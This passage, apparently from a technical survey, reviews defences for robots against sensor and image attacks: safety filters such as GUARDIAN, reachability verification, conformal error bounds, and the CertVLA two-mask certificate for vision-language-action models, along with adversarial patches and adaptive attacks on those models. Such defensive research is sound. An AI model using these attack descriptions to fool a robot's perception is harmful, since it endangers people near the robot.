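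Assumption 2 limits the size of the box when the filter intervenes. All states in the box from which a single command could take the robot out of the safe set must lie in one convex part of the region covered by Assumption 1. The assumption fails if the robot could be next to either the left wall or the right one. Because the box depends on the images the robot receives, the filter can check the assumption only while the robot is running.

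The proof considers one step at a time. If the policy's command has Φ ≥ 0, every possible next state is safe, including the true one. If the filter intervenes and the true state is far inside the safe set, any command is safe. In the remaining case, the true state is in the safe set but near its edge, so some command u† would keep it there, though u† is unknown. The filter controls one input, such as a steering angle, and if no command has Φ ≥ 0, it can choose the extreme command in the safe direction. That command goes at least as far in that direction as u†, so by Assumption 1 it gives the true state at least as high a V. Possible states that the filter could not keep safe do not matter, because none of them is the true state.

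### Testing GUARDIAN

Rober and colleagues simulated an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.021, which is about 5/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway when no filter was used, but the GUARDIAN filter kept it on. GUARDIAN took 0.032 seconds to compute each step, well within the 0.1 seconds between commands.

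For 3 metres of the route, the box of possible positions extended beyond the edge of the runway, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. To check the theorem, Rober and colleagues sampled 100,000 trajectories from the possible states, and all stayed on the runway. However, whenever a sampled state left the box, they moved it back in. The trajectories therefore did not follow the aircraft's motion exactly, which makes them weaker evidence for the theorem.

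In another test, a vehicle measured its distance to four landmarks and had to stay inside a 10-by-10-metre square. The attacker could change each measured distance by 0.05 and made the vehicle appear closer to the middle than it was. An ordinary reachability filter let the vehicle leave the square, whereas GUARDIAN kept it inside in all 20 trajectories for each of two landmark layouts. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the attack caused larger errors in some areas, and GUARDIAN became more cautious there without special tuning. A step took only 0.0042 seconds because the network was small.

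The third test compared GUARDIAN with the barrier methods on a system with one state variable that must stay between −1 and 1. An attack on the sensor has much more effect near the lower limit, where changing the reading by 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4, compared with about 0.02 near the upper limit.

| Filter | Attack limit 0.1 | Attack limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Safe, cautious only near the lower edge | Safe |
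| Measurement-robust | Safe, but more cautious | No valid command at some steps |
| Robust, fixed constants | Safe, equally cautious at both edges | Protects only an enlarged set |
| Robust, adjusted constants | Crosses the lower edge | Protects only an enlarged set |

The GUARDIAN paper chose this single example, which suits a filter that computes the error separately at each state. It notes that the barrier methods were not designed for adversarial attacks. GUARDIAN's guarantee also fails on this system if the attack is strong enough to make the box reach both edges at once.

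### Where GUARDIAN's guarantee stops

The proof covers only systems with one input. Rober and colleagues could use two inputs in the landmark test only because motion along one axis is independent of motion along the other. When several inputs are linked, there is no longer a single command that is furthest in the safe direction. The grid for V also limits the method to a few state dimensions, and all three tests were simulations.

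If Assumption 2 fails during a run, the filter still returns the command with the highest Φ, but that command is not guaranteed to be safe. Rober and colleagues do not specify a fallback. Stopping is an obvious fallback for an aircraft on a runway, but not for one in the air.

The error e on unattacked data needs its own justification, because network bounds limit how far an attack can move the estimate, but not how wrong the estimate was before the attack. Rober and colleagues assume that engineers can determine e by calibration after training. For camera images, this usually means measuring errors on a test set, which cannot rule out a larger error in fog or on another runway.

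Other filters handle more state dimensions by not using a grid. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulate several fallback manoeuvres at each step and allow only commands that keep a safe one available. Their filter takes a few milliseconds for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, and they also ran it on a real quadrotor and on a wheeled robot among pedestrians. Its guarantee generally covers only the next few seconds. The guarantee also assumes that the region the sensors report as safe is safe, and an attacker would falsify that report.

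### Fully compromised sensors

None of these bounds helps against an attacker who controls a whole sensor, so the robot again needs redundant sensors. If one of two distance sensors may be compromised and they report 1.0 and 2.0 metres, either could be right.

In general, identifying the state despite k compromised sensors requires that the readings over time still determine it after any 2k sensors are removed. Otherwise, two different states may produce the same readings on all but 2k sensors. An attacker who controls k of those 2k sensors can make them match the wrong state. Each state then conflicts with the readings of k sensors, so either could be the true one.

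The robot may be able to stay safe without identifying its true state. With the two distance sensors, a speed of at most 0.5 metres per second satisfies the barrier condition at both 1.0 and 2.0 metres. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions that guarantee safety for linear systems when several states remain possible. There may still be no command that is safe in every possible state, for example if one state requires a push to the left and another a push to the right.

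Finding the possible states takes a lot of computing, because any combination of sensors could be compromised. With 5 compromised sensors out of 20, there are 15,504 combinations. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) skips this step and bounds the barrier condition directly from past commands and readings. The bounds are conservative, so the robot may be more cautious than necessary. The paper also presents an intermediate version that makes the bounds less conservative by solving a smaller part of the original problem.

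### Verifying the whole loop before deployment

If the policy is fixed, engineers can use reachability to check it in advance and may find that it needs no filter. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the sensors, the estimator and the controller as one system, whose only outside influences are the estimation error and physical disturbances. Both act against the robot. In discrete time, the calculation is

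V(x) = min( c(x), min over errors and w of V(next state) )

The controller determines the command once the error is fixed, so there is no maximum over commands. If V is positive at a starting state, no sequence of errors within the limit can cause a failure before the end of the chosen period.

For a simple controller, one can compute the minimum exactly, and the calculation also gives the worst sequence of errors for any unsafe starting state. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues bound the commands it could output at each state and take the worst command within these bounds. The result is sound but may reject safe starting states.

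Because the calculation treats each state separately, it avoids much of the growth that affects box-based methods. In the earlier cart example, the box calculation included the possibility that the cart would end up 2 metres from the centre. Reachability combines each position with its own movement, which correctly shows that the cart reaches the centre.

Lin and colleagues also suggest using the method to choose a controller's settings, by computing V for each setting and taking the one with the largest safe region. An engineer can then see how much a faster setting shrinks the safe region.

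The method assumes that the estimate equals the true state plus a bounded error. One can always choose a large enough bound, but a single bound for all images has to cover the image with the largest error. Rober and colleagues object that the combined model is hard to obtain for complicated control systems and that the method cannot easily use information about an attack that emerges only during operation. Offline verification and a filter can complement each other, since a policy that is already safe from most starting states should need fewer interventions from the filter.

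### Error limits learned from data

Perception systems rarely come with a proven error limit, so engineers often estimate one from data, commonly with *conformal prediction*. To get a 95% limit from 99 independent calibration runs, they record the largest error in each run and take the 95th smallest of these errors. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its largest error has at least a 95% probability of being within this limit, whatever that distribution is.

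An *inverse perception contract* outputs a set that should contain the true value, rather than a single estimate. Earlier versions used one ellipsoid. Du, Kim and Lyu (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, train a network to output several ellipsoids, which can follow the outline of furniture more closely and leave the robot more room. Each ellipsoid is then treated as an obstacle with its own barrier function. The printed barrier function has its sign reversed, so a controller that used it as written would keep the robot inside the obstacle.

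Their guarantee is also statistical. With probability 1 − δ, a fixed network's average loss on new trials exceeds its measured loss on M independent trials by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)). With 1,000 trials and δ = 5%, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, and it is larger for a network trained on the same trials. Bounding the loss limits the average share of obstacle points that the ellipsoids miss, but not the probability of a collision, since a single missed point could cause one.

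An attacker can break guarantees of this kind by making the new run unlike the calibration runs. If no calibration error exceeded 0.1 metres and an attacker shifts the pedestrian's estimated position by 0.3 metres, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Collecting more attack-free data does not help, and calibrating on attacked data covers only attacks like those in the data.

GUARDIAN avoids this weakness by applying the calibrated error e only to the unattacked observation, which is somewhere in the perturbation set, and using network bounds to account for the effect of the attack. The calibration can still fail if the attack drives the robot into situations that were rare in the calibration data.

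A limit on position error also does not cover objects that the robot fails to detect. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) address this with a function that gives the probability of detecting an unsafe region from a given relative position. They derive a bound on the probability of staying safe, and they make the function pessimistic because a region that is hard to see in one image will probably be hard to see in the next. If a robot had an independent 50% chance of detecting a hazard in each of ten images, it would miss the hazard in all ten on only about one in 1,000 approaches, but an attacker who hid the hazard in every image would make the robot miss it on every approach.

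### Stress tests on a humanoid robot

Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested several common filters on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to reach targets with its arms. In one test, they left the sensors accurate and added obstacles. The table shows how many simulation steps the robot spent in collision.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
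|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field (repulsion from obstacles) | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Every filter allowed collisions once there were 15 obstacles, although none of the sensor data was wrong. In some runs, the software repeatedly reported that it had found no solution, so the obstacles may have left no command that satisfied all the constraints. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. The robot's arms also ended between 42% and 131% further from their targets with 30 obstacles than with 5, depending on the filter.

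They then falsified the distances the filters received, either adding random noise or delaying them by up to ten steps. The potential-field filter performed much worse with small and moderate noise, while the barrier function was fairly stable. With delayed data, however, the potential-field filter had the fewest collisions. A filter that works well under one kind of sensor fault may therefore be a poor choice for another.

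These results come from one task and few runs, because a full run often took several hours. The tests used noise and delay rather than attacks designed to cause a collision, so the filters could do considerably worse against a real attacker.

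## Certifying large camera-and-language robot policies

Safety filters need an estimate of the robot's state, and a network's output can be usefully bounded only if the network is fairly small. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) meet neither requirement, because they turn images directly into commands and have billions of parameters. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that researchers have validated most VLA defences only against a fixed list of attacks. CertVLA, which Lu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, comes with a proof that covers every attack in its perturbation set, but the proof does not by itself guarantee that the robot completes its task.

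### Why the earlier methods strain

Bounds on a network's output loosen with every layer. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bounded only a small network that turns 32 image features into commands. They left out the image encoder because including it would have made the bounds too loose to use. With three common training methods, the computed range of commands was still over 500 times as wide as the largest deviation they could produce with an attack. Training for tight bounds reduced the median ratio to 16.

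Randomized smoothing works for any architecture, but certifying a single output usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of the input, according to Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images for an image classifier takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes of GPU time per image.

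Seferis and colleagues show that far fewer copies can be enough. In their tests, 100 copies gave about half the certified radius that 10,000 gave. On four data-centre GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. The model they tested answers questions about images and does not control a robot, but they suggest treating a robot's discrete commands, such as "gripper-open", as classes. A second model would sort each output into a class. Their proof allows this second model to make mistakes, as long as it mistakes each of the two classes for the other equally often. If it mistook dangerous commands for safe ones more often than the reverse, the bound could be wrong.

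Smoothing is also poorly suited to sticker attacks, because its guarantee covers only image changes up to a certain ℓ2 length. With the noise that Seferis and colleagues used (σ = 0.5), even 10,000 noisy copies that all agree certify a radius of only 1.6, if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a length of √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate would not cover a one-pixel sticker that made this change. Policy smoothing needs only one noisy copy per step but has the same problem with stickers.

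Averaging continuous commands can also cause collisions. If half the noisy inputs lead to a command to steer left of an obstacle and half to a command to steer right, the average command steers the robot into it. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grouping similar outputs, averaging within each group and choosing one of the averages at random, with probability proportional to the group's size. This reduced a simulated quadrotor's collisions by 90% compared with earlier smoothing, but the paper does not test the method on a VLA.

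Certifying a network with noise added inside it, instead of to the image, requires a limit on how far an attack can shift the signal at the point where the noise is added. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, explain that attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an image, has no such limit when its inputs are unbounded. They add the noise before the first attention block, right after the first linear layer. When they added it after that block, the network learned to ignore the noise, and they could not certify anything.

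### Masks that must cover the patch

CertVLA does not analyse the network. It assumes that the attacker can change pixels only in one region that fits inside a P × P pixel square. The attacker can use any colours there, and the region can move from one query to the next. Each query runs the defence once on a new observation and produces a short sequence of actions.

The instruction, the joint sensors and the rest of the image must be free of attack, so the guarantee does not cover two stickers far apart or a painted object that becomes larger than the square in the image. A bright patch could also violate this requirement by making the camera darken the rest of the image.

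The defender does not know where the patch is, so CertVLA uses a fixed grid of square masks, each of which replaces part of the image with a neutral value. If the masks are M pixels wide and s pixels apart, one of them is certain to cover the patch if

P ≤ M − s + 1

If masks are M pixels wide and their left edges are s pixels apart, some mask starts at most s − 1 pixels to the left of the patch's left edge. That mask covers at least the first M − (s − 1) pixels of the image to the right of that edge, and the same holds vertically. In an image 224 pixels wide, masks 61 pixels wide with left edges 24 pixels apart therefore cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide. This takes eight positions in each direction, or 64 masks.

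A finer grid allows smaller masks for the same patch size, and smaller masks hide less of the scene. Lu and colleagues found that a finer grid raised both the success rate and the share of certified runs, while certifying against larger patches lowered both.

### The two-mask test

The defender doesn't know which mask covers the patch, so CertVLA applies a first mask i and computes the VLA's command sequence Aᵢ. It then adds each possible second mask j in turn and computes Aᵢⱼ. If every Aᵢⱼ is close to Aᵢ, the robot executes Aᵢ. Otherwise, CertVLA repeats the test with the next mask as i.

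One of the second masks must cover the patch. With that mask in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same two masks, so the patch cannot affect the VLA's output. Aᵢ passed the comparison with this output, so although the patch may still influence Aᵢ, the two differ by no more than the tolerance.

Suppose a VLA would move the arm forward, but a patch makes it move the arm left. If the first mask misses the patch, Aᵢ is left. The second mask that covers the patch then changes the action to forward, so the test fails. If the first mask covers the patch, Aᵢ is forward, and the test passes unless a second mask hides something needed to choose the action.

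Lu and colleagues measure closeness by taking the difference in each coordinate of each executed action, dividing it by the largest difference possible in that coordinate, and averaging the results. A deviation passes if this average distance is at most τ · Qᵢⱼ, apart from a tiny constant. Qᵢⱼ is the 95th percentile of the same distance for masks i and j in clean episodes. It is larger for masks that hide the cup than for masks that hide an empty corner of the table.

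Averaging can hide a brief but serious error. If the robot executes eight actions with seven coordinates each, opening the gripper instead of closing it for one action adds at most 1/56, or about 0.018, to the distance. A tolerance of 0.02 would permit this error, even though the robot might drop the cup as a result.

### Choosing the tolerance

The common factor τ comes from a separate set of clean episodes. For each episode, Lu and colleagues compute the smallest τ with which every query would pass:

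S = max over queries of [ min over first masks of ( max over second masks of distance/Qᵢⱼ ) ]

Conformal prediction then sets τ from the scores of n episodes, so that a new clean episode from the same distribution passes at every query with probability at least 1 − α.

Lu and colleagues set α to 0.5, so τ is roughly the median score, and the calibration guarantees only that half of all clean episodes will pass. A smaller α would let more episodes pass but would loosen the tolerance. Stopping the robot at the first failed query could therefore interrupt up to half of clean episodes. CertVLA instead continues with the sequence from the first mask with the lowest score so far, but without a guarantee. It stops testing each first mask at the first disagreement, so that score may miss much larger disagreements with masks it never tried.

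In simulation, however, far more than half of the attacked episodes passed, in one case 98%. The words "at least" in the guarantee do not explain this, because if no two scores are equal, the probability of passing is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), and with 99 calibration episodes it is exactly 50%. An attack would normally increase the disagreement between masked images and so lower the share that pass. A small calibration set could change that share a lot for one model by chance, but the average was above 50% for all four models under both kinds of attack.

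The most likely explanation is that the test episodes differed from the calibration episodes. For example, they may have been shorter, with fewer queries in which the maximum could reach a high value. The patch guarantee holds for any τ, so it does not require the two sets of episodes to be alike. But a large τ makes the test easy to pass, so a high certified share means little without the tolerance in centimetres and degrees.

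### What the theorems prove

Lu and colleagues prove that if a query passes, the executed sequence is within the tolerance of one the VLA would have produced at that moment with the patch erased and two masks in place. If every query passes, this holds throughout the episode. The proof makes no assumption about the patch's design, so it covers an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

This guarantees only that the robot agrees with the prediction, which may itself be wrong. A VLA that ignored its cameras would pass every query with a distance of zero and might never complete a task. Small deviations can also add up. A patch that shifted each movement by 1 millimetre in the same direction could move the arm 20 centimetres off course in 200 steps. A good policy would correct much of this drift, but the certificate does not guarantee that.

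To guarantee task success, Lu and colleagues add a condition called *dual-mask rollout correctness*. It requires success in every episode where each executed sequence is within the tolerance of an attack-free, doubly masked prediction. Tests cannot establish this condition because there are infinitely many such episodes, and assuming it comes close to assuming the task success it is meant to guarantee.

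CertVLA's certified success rate is the share of attacked test episodes in which the robot completed the task and every query passed. Unlike certified accuracy in image classification, this rate is not a lower bound for every allowed attack. It was measured under one kind of attack, and another patch could make more queries fail.

A stricter test would remove this dependence for a single query by requiring every first mask, not just one, to pass on the clean image. Whatever allowed patch the attacker then adds, at least one first mask covers it. The patch doesn't change any of the comparisons for that mask, so the query still passes. An engineer could measure how many recorded attack-free images meet this requirement. The result would hold for every allowed patch, but only in the recorded states.

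### How many times the model has to run

With 64 masks, CertVLA may need 4,161 runs per query: one on the unmasked image, 64 with one mask, and 64 × 64 = 4,096 with two. If each run took a tenth of a second and they ran one after another, a query would take about seven minutes.

Early stopping usually avoids most of this computation, because a single disagreement is enough to reject a first mask. In the best case, the first mask tried passes after 65 masked runs, or 6.5 seconds. The order of two masks doesn't matter if both fill in the same colour, so storing and reusing results would reduce the maximum to 2,080 runs. The runs are independent, so more GPUs would also shorten the total time.

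A patch that two cameras see needs a mask in both images. If the patch can be anywhere in each view, covering every combination of 64 mask positions per camera takes 4,096 pairs of masks, and the two-mask test could then need almost 17 million runs.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Lu and colleagues tested four VLAs on the four LIBERO task suites. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs several actions at once, and π₀.₅ is the successor to π₀. Each cell gives the success rate with CertVLA, then the certified success rate, both averaged over the suites. The last column gives the lowest certified rate in any suite under either kind of attack.

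| Model | Flat patch | Painted object | Lowest certified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94% / 82.5% | 70.3% / 56.3% | 30% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% / 94% | 78% / 76.8% | 37% |
| π₀ | 83.5% / 61.8% | 84% / 62.5% | 36% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.8% / 76.5% | 94.5% / 88.5% | 68% |

Results differ widely between suites, which the averages do not show. OpenVLA-OFT had a certified rate of 86% against flat patches on the suite with the longest tasks, but only 37% against painted objects. Many π₀ runs succeeded even though at least one query had failed the test. The table has no success rates for the same models without an attack, so it does not show how much the masks reduce performance.

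In the real-robot test, π₀.₅ controlled one arm in a pick-and-place task, with ten trials per condition. The last column gives exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Successes | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| Patch, no defence | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| Patch, with CertVLA | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Patch, with CertVLA, every query passed | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

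The increase from four successes to six is no evidence that the defence works on this robot. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.66, so a difference this large would be common even if CertVLA had no effect. The certified rate could be anywhere from very low to about two thirds.

### Defences without certificates

Uncertified defences usually need only one run of the model per query. During training, RobustVLA, by Guo and colleagues, adds to the demonstrated commands the small error that most increases the training loss. It also trains the VLA to give the same commands when its inputs are disturbed, and an algorithm keeps choosing the type of disturbance that currently does the most harm.

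On π₀, this raised the average success rate under 17 kinds of disturbance from 62.6% to 76.6% and lowered the rate without disturbance from 96.0% to 95.5%. Success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels in the image, but only from 31.4% to 36.0% with Gaussian noise in the commands. The disturbances were mostly noise, camera faults and reworded instructions. None was an optimised patch, so these figures are not comparable with CertVLA's.

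Adversarial fine-tuning does defend against patches. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrains a VLA's image encoder on attacked images. This retraining normally has to be repeated for each new task, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* that the result can be reused. They record how fine-tuning on two other tasks changes the encoder's weights, average the two changes, and scale the average up to the typical size of a single change. They then add this scaled average to the encoder's weights for the new task.

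On a real arm with printed patches, this raised the average success rate over four tasks from 20.3% to 45.8%. Fine-tuning on the new task itself reached 48.5%, and the undefended robot without a patch reached 68.0%. With 100 trials per task in each condition, chance could shift these averages by only about five percentage points.

The same study shows how much such results depend on the attack. On the long-task suite in simulation, the defence raised success under patches on both cameras from 10.0% to 79.4%, but success fell to 46.6% when the attacker recomputed the patches for the defended model. An OpenVLA model with the same defence succeeded in 2.0% of episodes on one suite and 0.8% on another when the attack disrupted the model's attention, a type of attack the fine-tuning had not included. Using a different fine-tuning method on the original tasks raised these figures to 71.8% and 43.2%.

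*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses the robot's joint sensors to check its camera. The joint angles determine where the arm should appear in the image, and the VLA's internal features indicate where the model locates it. Patches that work across many tasks tend to make these two positions differ. When the positions differ, the defence finds the parts of the image responsible and hides them from the encoder.

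In 20 real-world trials with a patch, the defence detected every attack and raised the number of successes from 5 to 16. The exact confidence intervals for the two success rates, 9% to 49% and 56% to 94%, do not overlap. In simulation, the defence changed the success rate on clean inputs by at most three percentage points in any suite. In the attacks tried, an attacker who knew the method could avoid detection only with patches that did little more harm than random ones. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that a patch could escape detection if it changes the model's perception of an object but not of the robot.

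The table compares the tests on real arms.

| Defence | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, with defence | Trials per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertVLA | 90% | 40% | 60% | 10 |
| Transferred fine-tuning | 68.0% | 20.3% | 45.8% | 400 |
| Joint-sensor check | 95% | 25% | 80% | 20 |

The defences were tested with different robots, tasks and patches, so the results in the table cannot be used to rank them. Still, the evidence for a practical benefit on real robots is stronger for both uncertified methods than for CertVLA. Because CertVLA works with any VLA, an engineer could also combine the approaches, for example by applying the two-mask test to a fine-tuned model.

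### Other guarantees for image-based policies

CertVLA is the only certified defence for VLAs in the related work reviewed by these two November 2026 papers. The closest other result is Huang and colleagues' method, which addresses a camera that has moved slightly. Their policy uses flow matching, as π₀ does to generate its commands, but is much smaller than a VLA.

The policy is trained to keep the computed range of commands narrow for small changes in the 32 image features. The camera is then shifted at random by up to 1 millimetre and 1 degree along each axis, and the largest change in the commands is recorded for each of 200 starting situations. Conformal prediction uses these records to set a 99% limit on the change. The median limit over three training runs was 0.111 in the units of the robot's commands, compared with 0.191 for ordinary fine-tuning.

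This limit holds for random camera shifts but not for an attacker who chooses the worst one. Only three of ten tasks had a policy that stayed above 85% success both with and without shifts, and ordinary training with image augmentation achieved this on only one task. For a deterministic guarantee, Huang and colleagues would need to prove which image features every allowed camera position can produce, which again requires bounds on the image encoder.

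*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) gives a theoretical limit for any VLA. The sum of a capability measure and a robustness measure cannot exceed the information in the correct action plus the information that the attacked image retains about the clean one. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the measured sum was about 7.8 units of information and the bound was 3,927. Because the bound is about 500 times the measured value, it does not show that current VLAs must give up performance to become more robust.

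## Setting the level of caution and reporting its cost

Most of the defences described so far have an adjustable level of caution. CertVLA's masks can hide more or less of the scene, and training can penalise risk more or less heavily. A barrier filter can keep a wide margin everywhere, while GUARDIAN widens the margin only where an attack has more effect. CARRL takes the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value, and its level of caution is set by the attack limit that the defender assumes.

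### What happens as the assumed limit grows

Everett and colleagues varied the assumed limit and the attacker's real limit separately in three simulated tasks. In the pedestrian simulation, the attacker could shift the pedestrian's reported position by up to 0.23 metres, and the pedestrian walked straight ahead without giving way. Each result averages 100 trials over five random seeds. Raising the assumed limit reduced collisions. It also increased the average reward up to a limit of about 0.1 metres, but the reward fell sharply beyond about 0.2 metres. At 2.0 metres, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even though its sensors were accurate in that test.

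In cartpole, an attack of up to 0.075 on each of the four readings reduced the undefended network's average reward from 200, the maximum, to 105. CARRL with an assumed attack limit of 0.1 restored the average to 200. Much larger assumed limits lowered the reward steeply at every attack strength. In Pong, the reward peaked when the assumed limit was about the same as the attacker's.

In all three tasks, stronger attacks required a larger assumed limit. Under random noise, the best limit in cartpole was smaller than the largest possible error. The attacker in these tests always chose errors at the edge of the perturbation set, whereas most random errors fall well inside it.

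Assuming a position error also gave the robot some protection in another test, where the sensors were accurate but the pedestrian sometimes tried to collide with it. Once a second, the pedestrian chose at random whether to head for the goal or for the robot's expected position. The robot kept more distance when it assumed an error, which reduced collisions, and the best limit to assume on that error tended to be larger for more aggressive pedestrians. CARRL's proofs don't cover this kind of attack.

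### Why the best-scoring limit may be unsafe

Choosing the limit with the highest reward in such a sweep can violate a requirement of CARRL's proofs, which is that the true state must be in the assumed set. If the attacker can shift each coordinate by 0.23 metres and the engineer assumes 0.15 because it scored best, an attacker who uses the full shift puts the true state outside the set at every step. The robot may still do well in tests, but its certificates no longer apply. A limit of 0.23 metres would cover the full shift, but it is in the range where the reward was already falling.

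The same problem arises with noise. If the errors in two coordinates are independent and spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, an assumed limit of 0.3 metres covers the error in each coordinate 60% of the time, but covers both errors together only 36% of the time.

Tuning for reward can also lead to a setting that causes more collisions, because a collision in the pedestrian simulation subtracts only a quarter of the reward that reaching the goal adds. Suppose a robot with a large assumed limit reaches its goal in 80 of 100 episodes and never collides, so its average reward is 0.80. With a smaller limit, it reaches the goal in 85 episodes and collides in the other 15, for a higher average of 0.81.

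The engineer should therefore base the assumed limit on an analysis of what the attacker can do, and use the sweep to find out how much performance is lost at that limit. If the loss is too large, the engineer can restrict the attacker, for example by authenticating sensor messages, or choose a smaller limit and claim protection only up to it.

### The cost of caution in the two-action example

In the earlier example, the sensor reports a pedestrian 1.0 metre away, and the robot can go on or turn. The table shows how the max-min rule's choice changes with the assumed limit.

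| Assumed limit | Worst case, going on | Worst case, turning | Action | Value lost if the reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.70 | 0.55 | Go on | 0 |
| 0.1 m | 0.60 | 0.54 | Go on | 0 |
| 0.2 m | 0.40 | 0.53 | Turn | 0.15 |
| 0.3 m | 0.20 | 0.52 | Turn | 0.15 |

At this reading, protection doesn't reduce performance until the limit reaches about 0.13 metres, where the choice changes. Above that, the robot loses 0.15 in performance whenever the sensor is right, and the loss doesn't grow as the limit rises.

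The assumed limit at which the robot's choice changes depends on the reading. The ordinary policy goes on whenever the reported distance is more than 0.87 metres. With an assumed limit of 0.3 metres, the robot goes on only above 1.17 metres. Caution therefore reduces performance only when the reported distance is between these two values, by up to 0.30. Over a whole episode, the loss depends on how often the reported distance is in that range, so the same setting may reduce performance very little in an empty corridor and a great deal in a crowd.

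### Four causes of lost performance

A robot can lose performance because the set of attacks it is designed for is larger than the real threat, because its bounds are loose, because it prepares for the worst case at every step, or because it reaches states unlike its training data. These causes can overlap, but they have different remedies, so they are worth measuring separately.

An engineer can separate much of the performance loss by source by repeating the same attack-free episodes with different decision rules. Replacing the computed bounds with the lowest Q-value over a dense sample of the set shows how much of the loss comes from loose bounds. Repeating the test with a smaller set shows how much comes from the size of the set. The remaining loss comes from the max-min rule itself and from errors in the learned Q-values.

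Preparing for the worst case at every step can lower average performance even when the set is right and the bounds are exact. In the example, turning gains 0.32 if the pedestrian is really 0.7 metres away, but loses 0.15 if the reading is right. If these are the only two possibilities, turning raises the average value only if the reading is false in more than about 32% of such decisions. An operator may still prefer to turn below that rate, because a collision can matter more than its effect on the average.

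### Tighter bounds

Loose bounds can make the robot cautious too early. With interval arithmetic, the lower bound for going on falls so quickly that the robot in the example turns at a limit of 0.05 metres instead of 0.13. If the engineer assumes a limit of 0.1 metres, all of the 0.15 loss comes from the interval bounds, and switching to Fast-Lin removes it. At a limit of 0.3 metres, even exact bounds would make the robot turn.

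As the pedestrian simulation showed, tighter bounds rarely change the action at small limits. They are more likely to help at larger limits, where Fast-Lin's bounds become much looser.

### Memory and additional sensors

In control engineering, using earlier readings to narrow the set of possible states is called *set-membership estimation*. Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes published an early version in 1971. Sun and Zheng's belief-based method combines it with the max-min rule.

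Venkatesh and colleagues tested this combination and found that how much it reduced performance without an attack varied widely between tasks. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained and run with the max-min rule and a narrowed set.

| Task | Clean score, ordinary | Clean score, max-min with memory | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 7.35 | −687 | 0.008 → 0.055 ms |
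| Continuous grid | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.035 → 0.081 ms |
| Cartpole | 500 | 500 | 0.034 → 1.14 ms |

Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the loss on the small grid was so large because a one-cell error is large on a 25-cell map, but they have not tested this on a larger map. They note that Sun and Zheng's method lost much less on Atari games, scoring 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong and 28.8 instead of 34 in Freeway. The result for the continuous grid may also be unreliable, because in shorter sweeps with only three random seeds, the average clean score was negative at every attack limit tried, including the one in the table.

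Memory helped the robot surprisingly little on the small grid when nobody attacked. The set still contained 3.6 cells on average, compared with 2.5 under attack. In 268 of 500 training runs, the robot scored lower in the episodes without an attack than against any of the 21 trained attackers.

The explanation is geometric. If the sensor is exactly right and the robot knows how it moves, the previous set moves with the true position after each step. It then coincides with the set around the new reading and rules nothing out. Only walls and similar constraints can shrink the set. When false readings change from step to step, their sets overlap less and so rule out more. Memory can therefore make a robot much safer under attack without making it less cautious when the sensor is right.

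A second sensor helps in both cases if its maximum error is smaller. If the attacker can shift the distance reading by up to 0.3 metres but a second sensor is always within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the robot only has to consider distances within 0.1 metres of the second reading. In the example, the robot would then go on and lose nothing. A second sensor with the same 0.3-metre limit would not narrow the range of possible distances when both readings were right.

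### What no policy can recover

No policy can avoid the part of the loss that comes from the sensor. Suppose the pedestrian is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.3 metres away, and the attacker reports 1.0 metre in both cases. A robot that knew the true distance would turn in the first case and continue in the second, for an average value of 0.76. A robot that has only this reading averages 0.60 if it continues and 0.55 if it turns. The best policy therefore loses 0.16, and the max-min rule, which turns, loses another 0.05.

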